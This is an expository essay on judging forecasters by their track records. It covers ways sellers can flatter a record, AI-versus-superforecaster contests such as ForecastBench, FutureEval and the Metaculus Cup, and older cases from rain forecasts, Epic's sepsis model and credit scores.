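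Withdrawing questions is another way to improve a record. Say a system gives each of 100 events an 80% chance and only 60 happen. It is overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.28. If the seller withdraws 25 of the 40 events that didn't happen as "ambiguous" or "no longer relevant", 60 of the remaining 75 happened. That is exactly 80%, so the system appears perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score improves to 0.16. The buyer can prevent this by keeping its own log and scoring every forecast in it, including those the seller has withdrawn.

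Questions can also drop out by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that after a company shuts down, newspapers write less about it, so an evaluator who builds questions from the news is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year, which would have been zero. Similarly, if a supplier goes bankrupt in March and the manufacturer removes it from the supplier list, nobody will ask in July whether its deliveries arrived on time.

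A seller can also choose which period to report. Over three years, a system with no skill has a 46% chance of passing the 5% test in at least one of the 12 quarters, and the seller can then advertise that quarter alone. The chance is higher if the seller can start and end the period on any day. A buyer can guard against this by naming the period before seeing any results, or by asking for the whole record.

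Even a complete record may be too short to include the event that matters. Foster and Vohra note that money managers can use derivatives to look good for years while concealing a small chance of a huge loss. A forecaster can likewise score well for years by underestimating the chance of rare disasters. Suppose a factory has a 2% chance of a serious fire each year, and one system forecasts 2% while another forecasts 0.1%. There is an 82% chance of ten years without a fire, in which case the second system will have the better score throughout. A buyer can detect the error much sooner by pooling the forecasts for hundreds of factories.

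### A good average that hides rare bias

Suppose a system gives its honest probability in 199 of every 200 answers, and in the other one says 80% when its honest probability is 50%. The biased answers might favour a carrier that pays the seller a commission, or tell customers what they like to hear. Each biased answer worsens the expected Brier score by (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09, so the average over all answers worsens by only 0.09/200 = 0.00045.

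To detect this by comparing the system with an otherwise equal rival, with the same standard deviation of 0.15, a buyer would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.00045² ≈ 870,000

resolved questions. The manufacturer, with 5,200 shipments a year, would need 168 years. Averaging dilutes the bias 200-fold, and the number of questions needed grows with the square of the dilution.

Suppose the manufacturer suspects the right carrier and can identify exactly which answers the system biases in its favour. About 16 resolved forecasts are enough to distinguish events that happen 80% of the time from events that happen 50% of the time. The system takes about 3,200 shipments, or seven months, to give that many biased answers.

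A vaguer suspicion still reduces the number of answers needed. Suppose the carrier appears in 5% of all answers and the system biases a tenth of those, so that forecasts for the carrier are three percentage points too high on average. Detecting this takes about 2,200 resolved answers about the carrier, or 44,000 answers in all. That is a twentieth of the original number, but still more than eight years of the manufacturer's shipments. A payment company with 100,000 forecasts a month would collect that many in two weeks.

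Buyers who search many topics for bias face the same problem as those who test many entrants. Checking 100 carriers at the 5% level will produce about five false accusations. A threshold of 0.05% avoids most of them and, in the best case, raises the number of forecasts needed only from 16 to about 37.

Some checks don't need outcomes. The manufacturer can give two carriers the same invented delivery record and ask about the same shipment twice, changing only the carrier's name. If the system favours one name by 30 points, a handful of these pairs will reveal it. But someone first has to think of whom the system might favour, and this check won't find a bias that depends on something other than the name.

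### Testing the reasoning behind a forecast

A correct forecast may rest on a memorised outcome, an invented source or a mistaken explanation, and a buyer would then have little reason to expect the next one to be correct. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure a forecast's reasoning separately from its answer. They gave AI systems already resolved questions, a simulated date and an archive of articles from before that date. In one version of the test, each system had to submit an answer, a probability, its sources and a diagram of the events it predicted would cause the outcome.

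Another AI system then used later articles to draw a reference diagram of what had led to each outcome. Chi and colleagues scored each forecast on the share of its sources that also appeared in the reference evidence, and on how many of the five most important events it had identified. An event counted only if the description matched and the date was within a week.

The main comparison covers six models and 525 pairs of a model and a question, after removing questions that opened before the model's training cutoff:

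| What the system could do | Relevant sources, correct forecasts | Relevant sources, incorrect forecasts | Key events found, correct forecasts | Key events found, incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a diagram without searching | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search only | 63.7% | 61.5% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Search and draw a diagram | 62.6% | 48.0% | 10.8% | 8.0% |

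Without search, the systems identified the key events about as rarely when their forecasts were right as when they were wrong, so their correct answers are little evidence that they understood the causes. With both search and a diagram, correct forecasts had noticeably better sources but still missed about nine in ten of the key events. Good evidence didn't guarantee a good forecast either. Asking for a diagram lowered overall accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%, and Chi and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to turn relevant evidence into a probability.

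GPT-5.4 may have remembered some of the answers it got right. Without search, it got 69% right on the full set of questions, but 53% on those that opened after its training cutoff. Its fresher knowledge of the earlier events could account for part of that difference, as in any backtest.

The reference diagrams are unreliable. When human reviewers checked 492 of the events, they accepted 68%, rejected 23% for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the claim, and left the rest unresolved. Hindsight can also make the comparison unfair to a forecaster, because a reference diagram made after a surprise will emphasise whatever caused it. These scores are more useful for finding suspicious forecasts than for ranking systems.

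The manufacturer can run a simpler test on its own forecasts. If the system gives shipment 47 a 70% chance of being late and cites a port strike, an employee can first check that the cited report exists and describes the right port. They can then ask the system again, adding that the strike has ended. If the answer is still 70%, the strike probably had little effect on the forecast.

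## What live contests show about AI forecasters

In a live contest, AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the outcomes or found them on a web page. The organiser keeps the log, so sellers can't remove their failures from it. Two continuing contests, ForecastBench and FutureEval, compare AI systems with expert human forecasters, and in 2026 the two groups performed almost equally well in both. A third, the Metaculus Cup, is open to anyone, and in September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time.

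### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Software writes half of them from data series on armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The institute takes the other half, the "market questions", from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The deadlines range from a week to ten years away.

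The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. The newest AI systems have answered none of those questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), explains the adjustment using the benchmark's public code. For a market question, the institute takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

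Suppose the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.10 on questions where the market price scored 0.12, and an AI system gets 0.07 on easier questions where the price scored 0.08. Lower is better, so the AI has the better Brier score. But the adjusted scores, which subtract the price's score, are −0.02 for the superforecasters and −0.01 for the AI, so the superforecasters beat the market by more.

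A new entry joins the main ranking 50 days after its first forecast, when enough questions have resolved to make its rank fairly stable. Before that, usually after about ten days, it appears on a preliminary board that covers only the data-series questions. Early leads on that board can disappear. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

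### The claim of likely parity

In January 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI entries by 0.017 Brier points. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described this gap as about a year of AI progress. They expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% range from January 2026 to November 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July. It had tested whether each leading AI entry differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before concluding that a difference is real. The top entry, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Two entries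 from xAI had 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

The institute couldn't find a difference in these figures, but that doesn't show there is none. A modest human lead could easily produce a p-value of 0.15, especially since only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. Those 57 questions count for half of their overall score, and their 521 results on data series count for the other half.

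Cassi's entry also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute thinks these questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because they often require judgment about new, one-off events, while data-series questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates. On the preliminary board, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

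The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the statistical method linking them to today's questions becomes less reliable with time. It also notes that the margins of error overlap so much that the results fit parity between humans and AI better than an AI lead. It has announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, along with new data-series questions and questions that call for a range of quantities.

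### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, objected later that month in *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong.

Its first complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. It isn't clear whether this favours the AI systems or the humans. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI themselves. But if market prices have also become more accurate, today's AI systems are being compared with a tougher reference than the human forecasters were. The different mix of questions seems to matter little. Dominus found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market price on questions that are hard for the market, but correcting for this moved the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

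The objection about working conditions is more convincing. The superforecasters answered many questions under time pressure, largely alone and with little updating. About eight people answered each question, whereas a basic job at Good Judgment uses at least 16, who discuss their forecasts and revise them as news arrives. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials, teams beat individuals. The institute's comparison uses the median of the individual forecasts, which captures some of the benefit of a crowd but none of the benefit of discussion. So the AI systems have matched human forecasts that fall short of the best people can make. A buyer may not mind, because hiring a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

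Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really questions about a data series from another source, and all the questions are yes-or-no. Good Judgment's clients more often want a range of quantities, or an answer about a novel crisis on which there is little data. The objection is fair for a government worried about a coup. But the manufacturer wants to know which shipments will be late next month and has thousands of past deliveries to learn from, so its questions are rather like the ones Good Judgment considers unrepresentative.

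The last objection is that AI systems may copy market prices. The institute itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

### Matching people without beating the market

Entrants can copy the market's forecast because ForecastBench includes a market price, from ten days before the forecast is due, in the text of each market question. The superforecasters also had a market price. Dominus therefore examined how many entrants had added anything to the market's forecast. By 11 August 2026, 527 entries had at least 50 resolved market questions, counting the superforecasters' median as one entry. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it.

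It is hard to show that an entry "demonstrably" beat the market when 527 entries are tested. An entry with no edge has a 2.5% chance of appearing to beat the market in an ordinary test. Ninety entries had not clearly lost, so luck alone would make about two of them look like winners. Two entries did look like winners, Cassi's with a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' with 0.017. Dominus then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%. For a single entry among 527 to pass, it would need a p-value of about 0.05/527, or 0.0001, and both p-values were far higher.

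Dominus still takes both near-misses seriously because other people had named them before the analysis. This reason is stronger for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human reference, than for Cassi's entry. The institute named that entry because it had come top, partly on the same questions, so luck may have helped to select it.

The figure of 442 out of 527 entries also needs correcting. Dominus writes that these entries did worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days later and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the price shown). An entrant that repeated the price it was shown would therefore tend to fail. Of the 273 entries on the published ranking, 204 (75%) do no better than such an entrant, which is less dramatic but still a poor result for most of the field.

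Parity with people and failure to beat the market can both hold because they come from different comparisons. These are the adjusted scores on market questions, where zero means equal to the price on the due date:

| Forecaster | Adjusted score (lower is better) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |
| Cassi | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |

The gap between the two is only 0.005, too small to show which is better. Both seem slightly better than the market, but not by enough to hold up after the correction. The explanation is simpler for other entries. The overall ranking gives half its weight to data series, so a system can match the superforecasters overall and still do worse than the market price on market questions. Similarly, if the manufacturer's dispatcher and AI system both start from the carrier's published arrival estimate, they may score equally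 well without either improving on that estimate.

The price is worth a great deal to a weak forecaster. The institute ran its own models, which lack the search tools that many entrants use, on the same questions with and without it. It reports the results on a scale from 0 to 100, where always saying 50% earns 50. Without the price, the models scored 51.5. With it they scored 68.1, while submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the models' own opinions made it worse. (Figures on this scale aren't comparable over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old, because the average question in the pool had become harder.)

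It is harder to establish whether the leading entries copy market prices. Several anonymous entries near the top were within half a percentage point of a market price on 41% to 67% of questions. But half of all market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster will agree with the market. Some use of prices is also open and sensible. Bastani and colleagues reported that the January version of Cassi's system compared its forecast with the price and reconsidered if they were far apart, which improved its score by nearly 0.01. One superforecaster similarly wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

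This matters to a buyer because an AI forecaster's good score on market questions may depend on having the market price. The manufacturer can't supply a price for shipment 47, since nobody trades contracts on it.

### Federal Reserve decisions

The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions, in a backtest going back to November 2024 with controls against leakage. In Good Judgment's summary of the article, the AI only matched the market. This may be because the AI used market forecasts itself. According to its own explanations, it relied heavily on market-based trackers before the April 2026 meeting, and its starting points before the September 2025 meeting included futures and Polymarket prices.

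Superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices at predicting the Fed's rate decisions in 2024–2025, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted in Good Judgment's *Superforecasters continue to beat the market*. Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

This test is useful because it measures whether anyone can spot a wrong price, but it is small. The Fed holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so it had made only about 14 decisions since November 2024, and one misjudgment about inflation could affect the forecasts for several of them. The September example is also less impressive than it sounds. Saying 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by 0.0064. If the Fed had left rates alone, the Brier score would have been 1 instead of 0.85, and the log score would have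 been minus infinity.

### FutureEval

FutureEval is Metaculus's (2026) name for a series of contests that began in 2024. Its design avoids several of the problems Good Judgment complained about. People and AI systems answer the same new questions in the same week. The ten professional forecasters can see and discuss each other's forecasts, which Metaculus hides from the AI systems, or "bots". The professionals have three days for each question, and the bots answer in the last hour and a half.

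In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, 99 of which the professionals also answered. Metaculus used the other 198 to choose a team of the ten best bots, then compared the team's combined forecast with the professionals' combined forecast on the 99 shared questions. Choosing the team on separate questions mattered because picking the bots that did best on the 99 would have rewarded luck.

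The score for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

using the probability each side gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals 70%, the bots score −15. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. The last column translates each season's average into the probability the bots gave to the actual outcomes:

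| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? | Bots' probability, compared with the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 0.3% lower |

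The bots showed no progress against the professionals for a year, then almost caught up. Good Judgment's reply, written in July 2026, cited Metaculus as saying that the professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". The spring results, which appeared in September, made that out of date.

Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. The 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, and results varied so much between questions that confirming a real gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,700 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins on many of the rest. The summer result is also less conclusive than its small gap suggests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the gap of 0.26 points a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points in each direction. The true summer difference could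 therefore favour either side by more than the spring gap.

Professionals lead bots more clearly when forecasters are compared individually rather than in teams. In spring, professionals would have taken nine of the top ten places in a joint ranking. In summer they took six, including the first four. The bots' results therefore depend more on combining forecasts, though adding more bots helps only up to a point. All 274 summer bots combined scored −12.08.

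Results by question type are tentative because the samples are small. In spring the bots were behind on 63 yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and nine multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but ahead on numeric questions (+3.5). A year earlier they had been far behind on all three types. If the lead on numeric questions lasts, it will weaken Good Judgment's argument that yes-or-no questions make AI look better than it is.

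### The Metaculus Cup

An AI system won the summer Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, in a field of hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This result is weaker evidence than FutureEval's results, though it is more striking.

Most people who enter a cup don't take it very seriously. In the spring 2026 cup, only 54 of about 1,130 entrants answered more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants. But Metaculus points out that it was also 33rd among the 54 regulars, which is below the middle. A bot can forecast without breaks, so part of its advantage comes from answering more questions, which is useful but different from having good judgment.

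Luck also matters more in a cup than in FutureEval, because the luckiest of many skilled entrants tend to finish near the top of a ranking, while FutureEval compares two teams chosen beforehand. Preseen came third in the spring cup and missed the top five in summer.

Two AI systems in the top two places are harder to dismiss than one, but how surprising that is depends on how many of the serious entrants were AIs. If ten of 54 equally skilled entrants were AIs, they would take both places about 3% of the time, and if 25 were, about 21% of the time. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although it describes AI forecasters as now close to human performance. The tournaments do show that AI systems can compete with strong amateurs over a season, which earlier bots could not do.

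### Will AI pull ahead on geopolitics?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. No contest result has yet contradicted this. The professionals were still slightly ahead in summer 2026, and ForecastBench shows parity at most. But one bot team went from 18% behind to about 1% behind in a year. These results don't strongly support the prediction either, because a system that was going to overtake people would also draw level first.

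AI forecasters may not get much better than the best people, who may already be near the limit of how predictable world events are. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets were only 3% better than simple statistical models for sport and 6% better for film takings. The writer responds that sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain. He also argues that 3% is a larger improvement than it sounds, because going from a statistical model to a market helped half as much as adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home. He gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

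The contests can't settle this yet. FutureEval's 99 shared questions came from a pool covering 17 subjects, so only a handful can have been about geopolitics. ForecastBench has many questions on armed conflict, but they mostly ask whether a count of incidents will rise, which is quite different from judging whether a ceasefire will hold. Many members of an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar distinction in February 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. They thought AI excelled where data is plentiful and struggled with geopolitical judgment where data is scarce. Still, the median superforecaster on the panel expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

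If people, AI systems and markets get similar scores, that won't prove there is a ceiling on accuracy, since they may all be relying on the same prices. A better test would give AI systems and teams of trained people several hundred geopolitical questions that have no market price. The organiser would also have to decide whether the people may use AI. Top forecasters already do, according to Telling the Future, so a team may match an AI system partly because it uses AI itself.

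### How far the results reach

The evidence differs by type of question and by how far ahead the forecast looks:

| Kind of question | How far ahead | What the contests show |
|---|---|---|
| Data series | Weeks to a few months | Several AI systems match superforecasters, and some probably beat them |
| Public events with a market price | Weeks to a few months | The best system is level with superforecasters, but most do worse than the price |
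| Mixed public events, answered by people in the same week | Up to about four months | A team of the best bots is level with professionals, give or take several points |
| Geopolitics with little data | Any | Too few questions to tell |
| Effects of a choice or event | Any | AI was clearly worse in 2025 |
| Any subject | Years | Hardly any results yet |

The horizons are short because AI systems change quickly. Cassi's leading entry has the date 10 May 2026 in its name, so its oldest forecasts were about two months old when the institute announced likely parity in July, while the superforecasters' answers had had two years to resolve. The systems that answered ForecastBench's ten-year questions will be long obsolete by the time those questions resolve.

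AI systems that forecast ordinary questions well may do worse on conditional ones, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea. Experts at the institute think current systems are still behind top superforecasters on these questions, and are preparing a new test.

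Researchers are also working on causal questions, using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. They can then check an AI system's forecast of that decision's effect against a known answer, which is almost never possible in the real world. Good forecasts in the game wouldn't show whether the skill carries over to real decisions, such as a manufacturer's decision to change carriers.

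## What track records did to sellers of other forecasts

Organisers have scored AI forecasters against people for only about two years, too short a time to show whether a track record changes what companies sell. Older kinds of forecasting provide better evidence. People could check rain forecasts, hospital warning systems, credit ratings and predictions of company earnings against outcomes, and often did, but the sellers responded very differently from one another.

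### Chances of rain

When Brier published his score in 1950, meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to judge forecasts, partly because they couldn't agree on what made a forecast good. In 1965, the US government's weather service began giving the chance of rain as a percentage nationwide. Its forecasters find out within a day whether it rained. Sangster and Manker (1987), who worked for the service, argue in *Some Proposals for Modifying the Probability of Precipitation Program* that checking the percentages is especially important because of the feedback it provides.

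Murphy and Winkler concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), they found the weather service's rain forecasts fairly well calibrated and unbiased, though weaker at telling wet days from dry ones. Taxpayers fund the service, so it didn't have to please customers or worry about losing them.

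The Weather Channel, which earns much of its money from advertising, had a worse record. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) analyzed 169,163 of its online forecasts for 42 places between November 2004 and January 2006. They copied the forecasts from the website every day because nobody archived them. The channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, but it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the errors were mostly in forecasts that gave a low chance of rain.

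Bickel and Kim's method may explain some of the gap, because for same-day forecasts they counted only the rain that fell after they collected the forecast in the late morning. But the day-ahead forecasts, which they compared with a full 12 hours of weather, also overstated small chances of rain.

A commercial forecaster has a reason to overstate a small chance of rain. On 100 days with a 5% chance of rain, it will rain on about five. People who get wet will blame the forecaster if the forecast was 5%, but they have less to complain about if it was 20%. Hardly anyone complains about the other 95 days, because a dry afternoon feels like good luck. The exaggeration leads viewers to cancel a few picnics unnecessarily, but it protects the company's reputation. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the journalist Nate Silver describes this "wet bias" as well known in the business and attributes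 it to viewers noticing unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine.

Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at the channel, give a technical explanation and mention no commercial motive. The channel's forecasters chose a description, such as "partly cloudy" or "isolated thunder", rather than setting the percentage directly. A program then changed the other figures as little as possible to fit the description. Any chance below 30% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same. Both explanations could be right, since the company had little reason to replace the software if its customers didn't mind the error.

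The problem would have been hard to see in the channel's average score. If the channel had said 5.5% instead of 20% on those occasions, its same-day Brier score would have improved only from 0.095 to 0.089.

The channel's forecasts for more than a week ahead were worse. For the eighth day ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. These forecasts scored 12% worse than always forecasting the base rate would have. Computers produced them, and people rarely edited them. A ten-day forecast looks more useful than a six-day one, and few viewers will remember after eight days what the channel said.

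Bickel and Kim also list the skill scores that Murphy and Winkler had found for the public service, measured against the base rate:

| Season and forecaster | Same day | One day ahead | Two days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–March, public service | 57% | 38% | 30% |
| October–March, Weather Channel | 44% | 39% | 29% |
| April–September, public service | 37% | 24% | 21% |
| April–September, Weather Channel | 23% | 19% | 15% |

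The public service did better in the warm months and about equally well in the cool ones, apart from same-day forecasts. But the figures come from different years and places, so they don't establish which forecaster was better.

*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) made a fairer comparison, using almost 13 million forecasts made over the same two years by the public service, the Weather Channel and a smaller company, CustomWeather. The public service had the most accurate day-ahead forecasts, but CustomWeather beat it at two and three days. The Weather Channel trailed both. The public service was also biased, though it had nothing to sell. At three days, it understated the chance of rain by an average of six percentage points.

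For a long time, viewers had little evidence about which forecasts were most accurate. *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media* (Brooks, Witt and Eilts, 1997) compared about a year of forecasts from the public weather service and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City, and found no clear winner. Forecasting companies now use such comparisons in their advertising. The company behind the Weather Channel's website and app calls itself the world's most accurate forecaster, citing a study by ForecastWatch, a firm that Floehr founded. The company commissioned the study, so customers should check which measures and periods it covered.

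### A sepsis warning that came with the software

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills more than 350,000 people in the United States each year. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems for patient records. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A hospital usually knows within days or weeks which patients developed sepsis, so a large one could have tested the model on its own records within months.

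Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The researchers measured discrimination by the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the Michigan test found 63%.

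At the alert level the researchers tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Of those flagged, 12% involved sepsis, compared with 7% of all stays. The model caught 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not promptly treated with antibiotics. That is one for every 38 patients it flagged, so a nurse might reasonably have stopped checking its alerts.

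Epic may not have miscalculated. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* says that Epic identified cases partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by detecting signs that a clinician was already concerned. A later Michigan study supports this suspicion. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the original model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, and 62% when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, the point at which a warning would help most, it scored 53%, barely better than guessing.

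Epic said the 2021 study had left out the fine-tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model (MedCity News, 2021). The objection has some merit, but a hospital that had trusted Epic's figures would not have known how much the tuning mattered. The Michigan researchers complained that performance claims for such models often circulate in confidential documents without peer review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

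Hospitals also had reasons to adopt the model that were unrelated to accuracy. Epic didn't charge for it. Epic also paid hospitals up to $1 million for adopting predictive models and making other upgrades, according to an investigation by the health news site STAT, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic says the scheme was voluntary and required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on sepsis, and a warning system shows that a hospital is doing something about it.

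Buying a model for protection against blame is more dangerous when its warnings are poor. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of a separate model for children, on 166,943 emergency visits in New York. The model missed 64% of the 189 sepsis cases, and the researchers warned that using it to satisfy screening mandates could create a false sense of security. Of the children it didn't flag, 99% were free of sepsis, but only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been right 99.9% of the time. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's, and that children at an Atlanta hospital had received fluids faster after the hospital adopted the model.

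Some hospitals switched off the adult model's alerts, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Others spent a year or more refining the model and reported benefits. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a more favourable study of sepsis warnings, conducted by the Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University. A model that ranks patients poorly may still help if its alerts lead staff to examine them sooner.

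Epic released a new version in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis and a way to train the model on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems:

| Measure | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figure for area under the curve | 76–83% | 83–86% |
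| Area under the curve in this test | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a level that caught 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's claim about the new model now roughly matches the independent results. All four health systems had first tuned the model to their own patients, and doctors' responses to the alerts may have influenced which patients the study counted as having sepsis. Even so, the new model performed better than the old one at every site.

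Epic told Becker's, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun the new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The study apparently didn't prompt the redesign, though publicity may have shaped it or sped it up.

Better forecasts also spread slowly. In August 2025, three years after the new version's release, 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original. Rivals have begun to advertise results. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University. The university says the system has reduced deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). The figure comes from the developer's side, as Epic's first figures did.

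### Credit scores and credit ratings

A lender that keeps its loans is close to an ideal customer for forecasts, because it loses money when it trusts a bad one. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ranks people by their chance of falling at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. A bank with 100,000 credit card accounts will see thousands of customers fall that far behind. The bank can test a rival score by asking the credit bureaus, which keep old files, how that score would have ranked the same customers two years earlier. Little later information can leak into this backtest if the bureau uses the old files unaltered.

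Lenders use their own repayment records to convert credit scores into probabilities of default, because people with a given score default more often in a recession. In 2011 guidance, US bank regulators also told banks to check their models' predictions against outcomes, including models they buy from others. These checks leave out applicants the lender rejected, but they give it good reason to drop a score that ranks borrowers badly.

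Customers can't always act on the results. For about two decades, the two government-backed companies that buy most US mortgages, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, required old versions of FICO's credit scores. A lender that wanted to sell them its loans had to use those versions even if another score did better in its own tests. The two companies' regulator approved a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, in 2022, but lenders couldn't use it for these loans until 2025.

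*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig, 2010) studied subprime mortgages that lenders had sold to investors, passing on the risk. By a rule of thumb, investors bought loans more readily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. A borrower with 621 should be slightly safer than one with 619, yet loans just above the line defaulted 10–25% more often than loans just below it. Keys and colleagues infer that lenders made fewer checks of their own, such as verifying incomes, when they expected to sell the loan. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) dispute this, arguing that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for closer checks whether or not they planned to sell. If Keys and colleagues are right, the score still helped predict defaults, but lenders checked less for risks it didn't capture.

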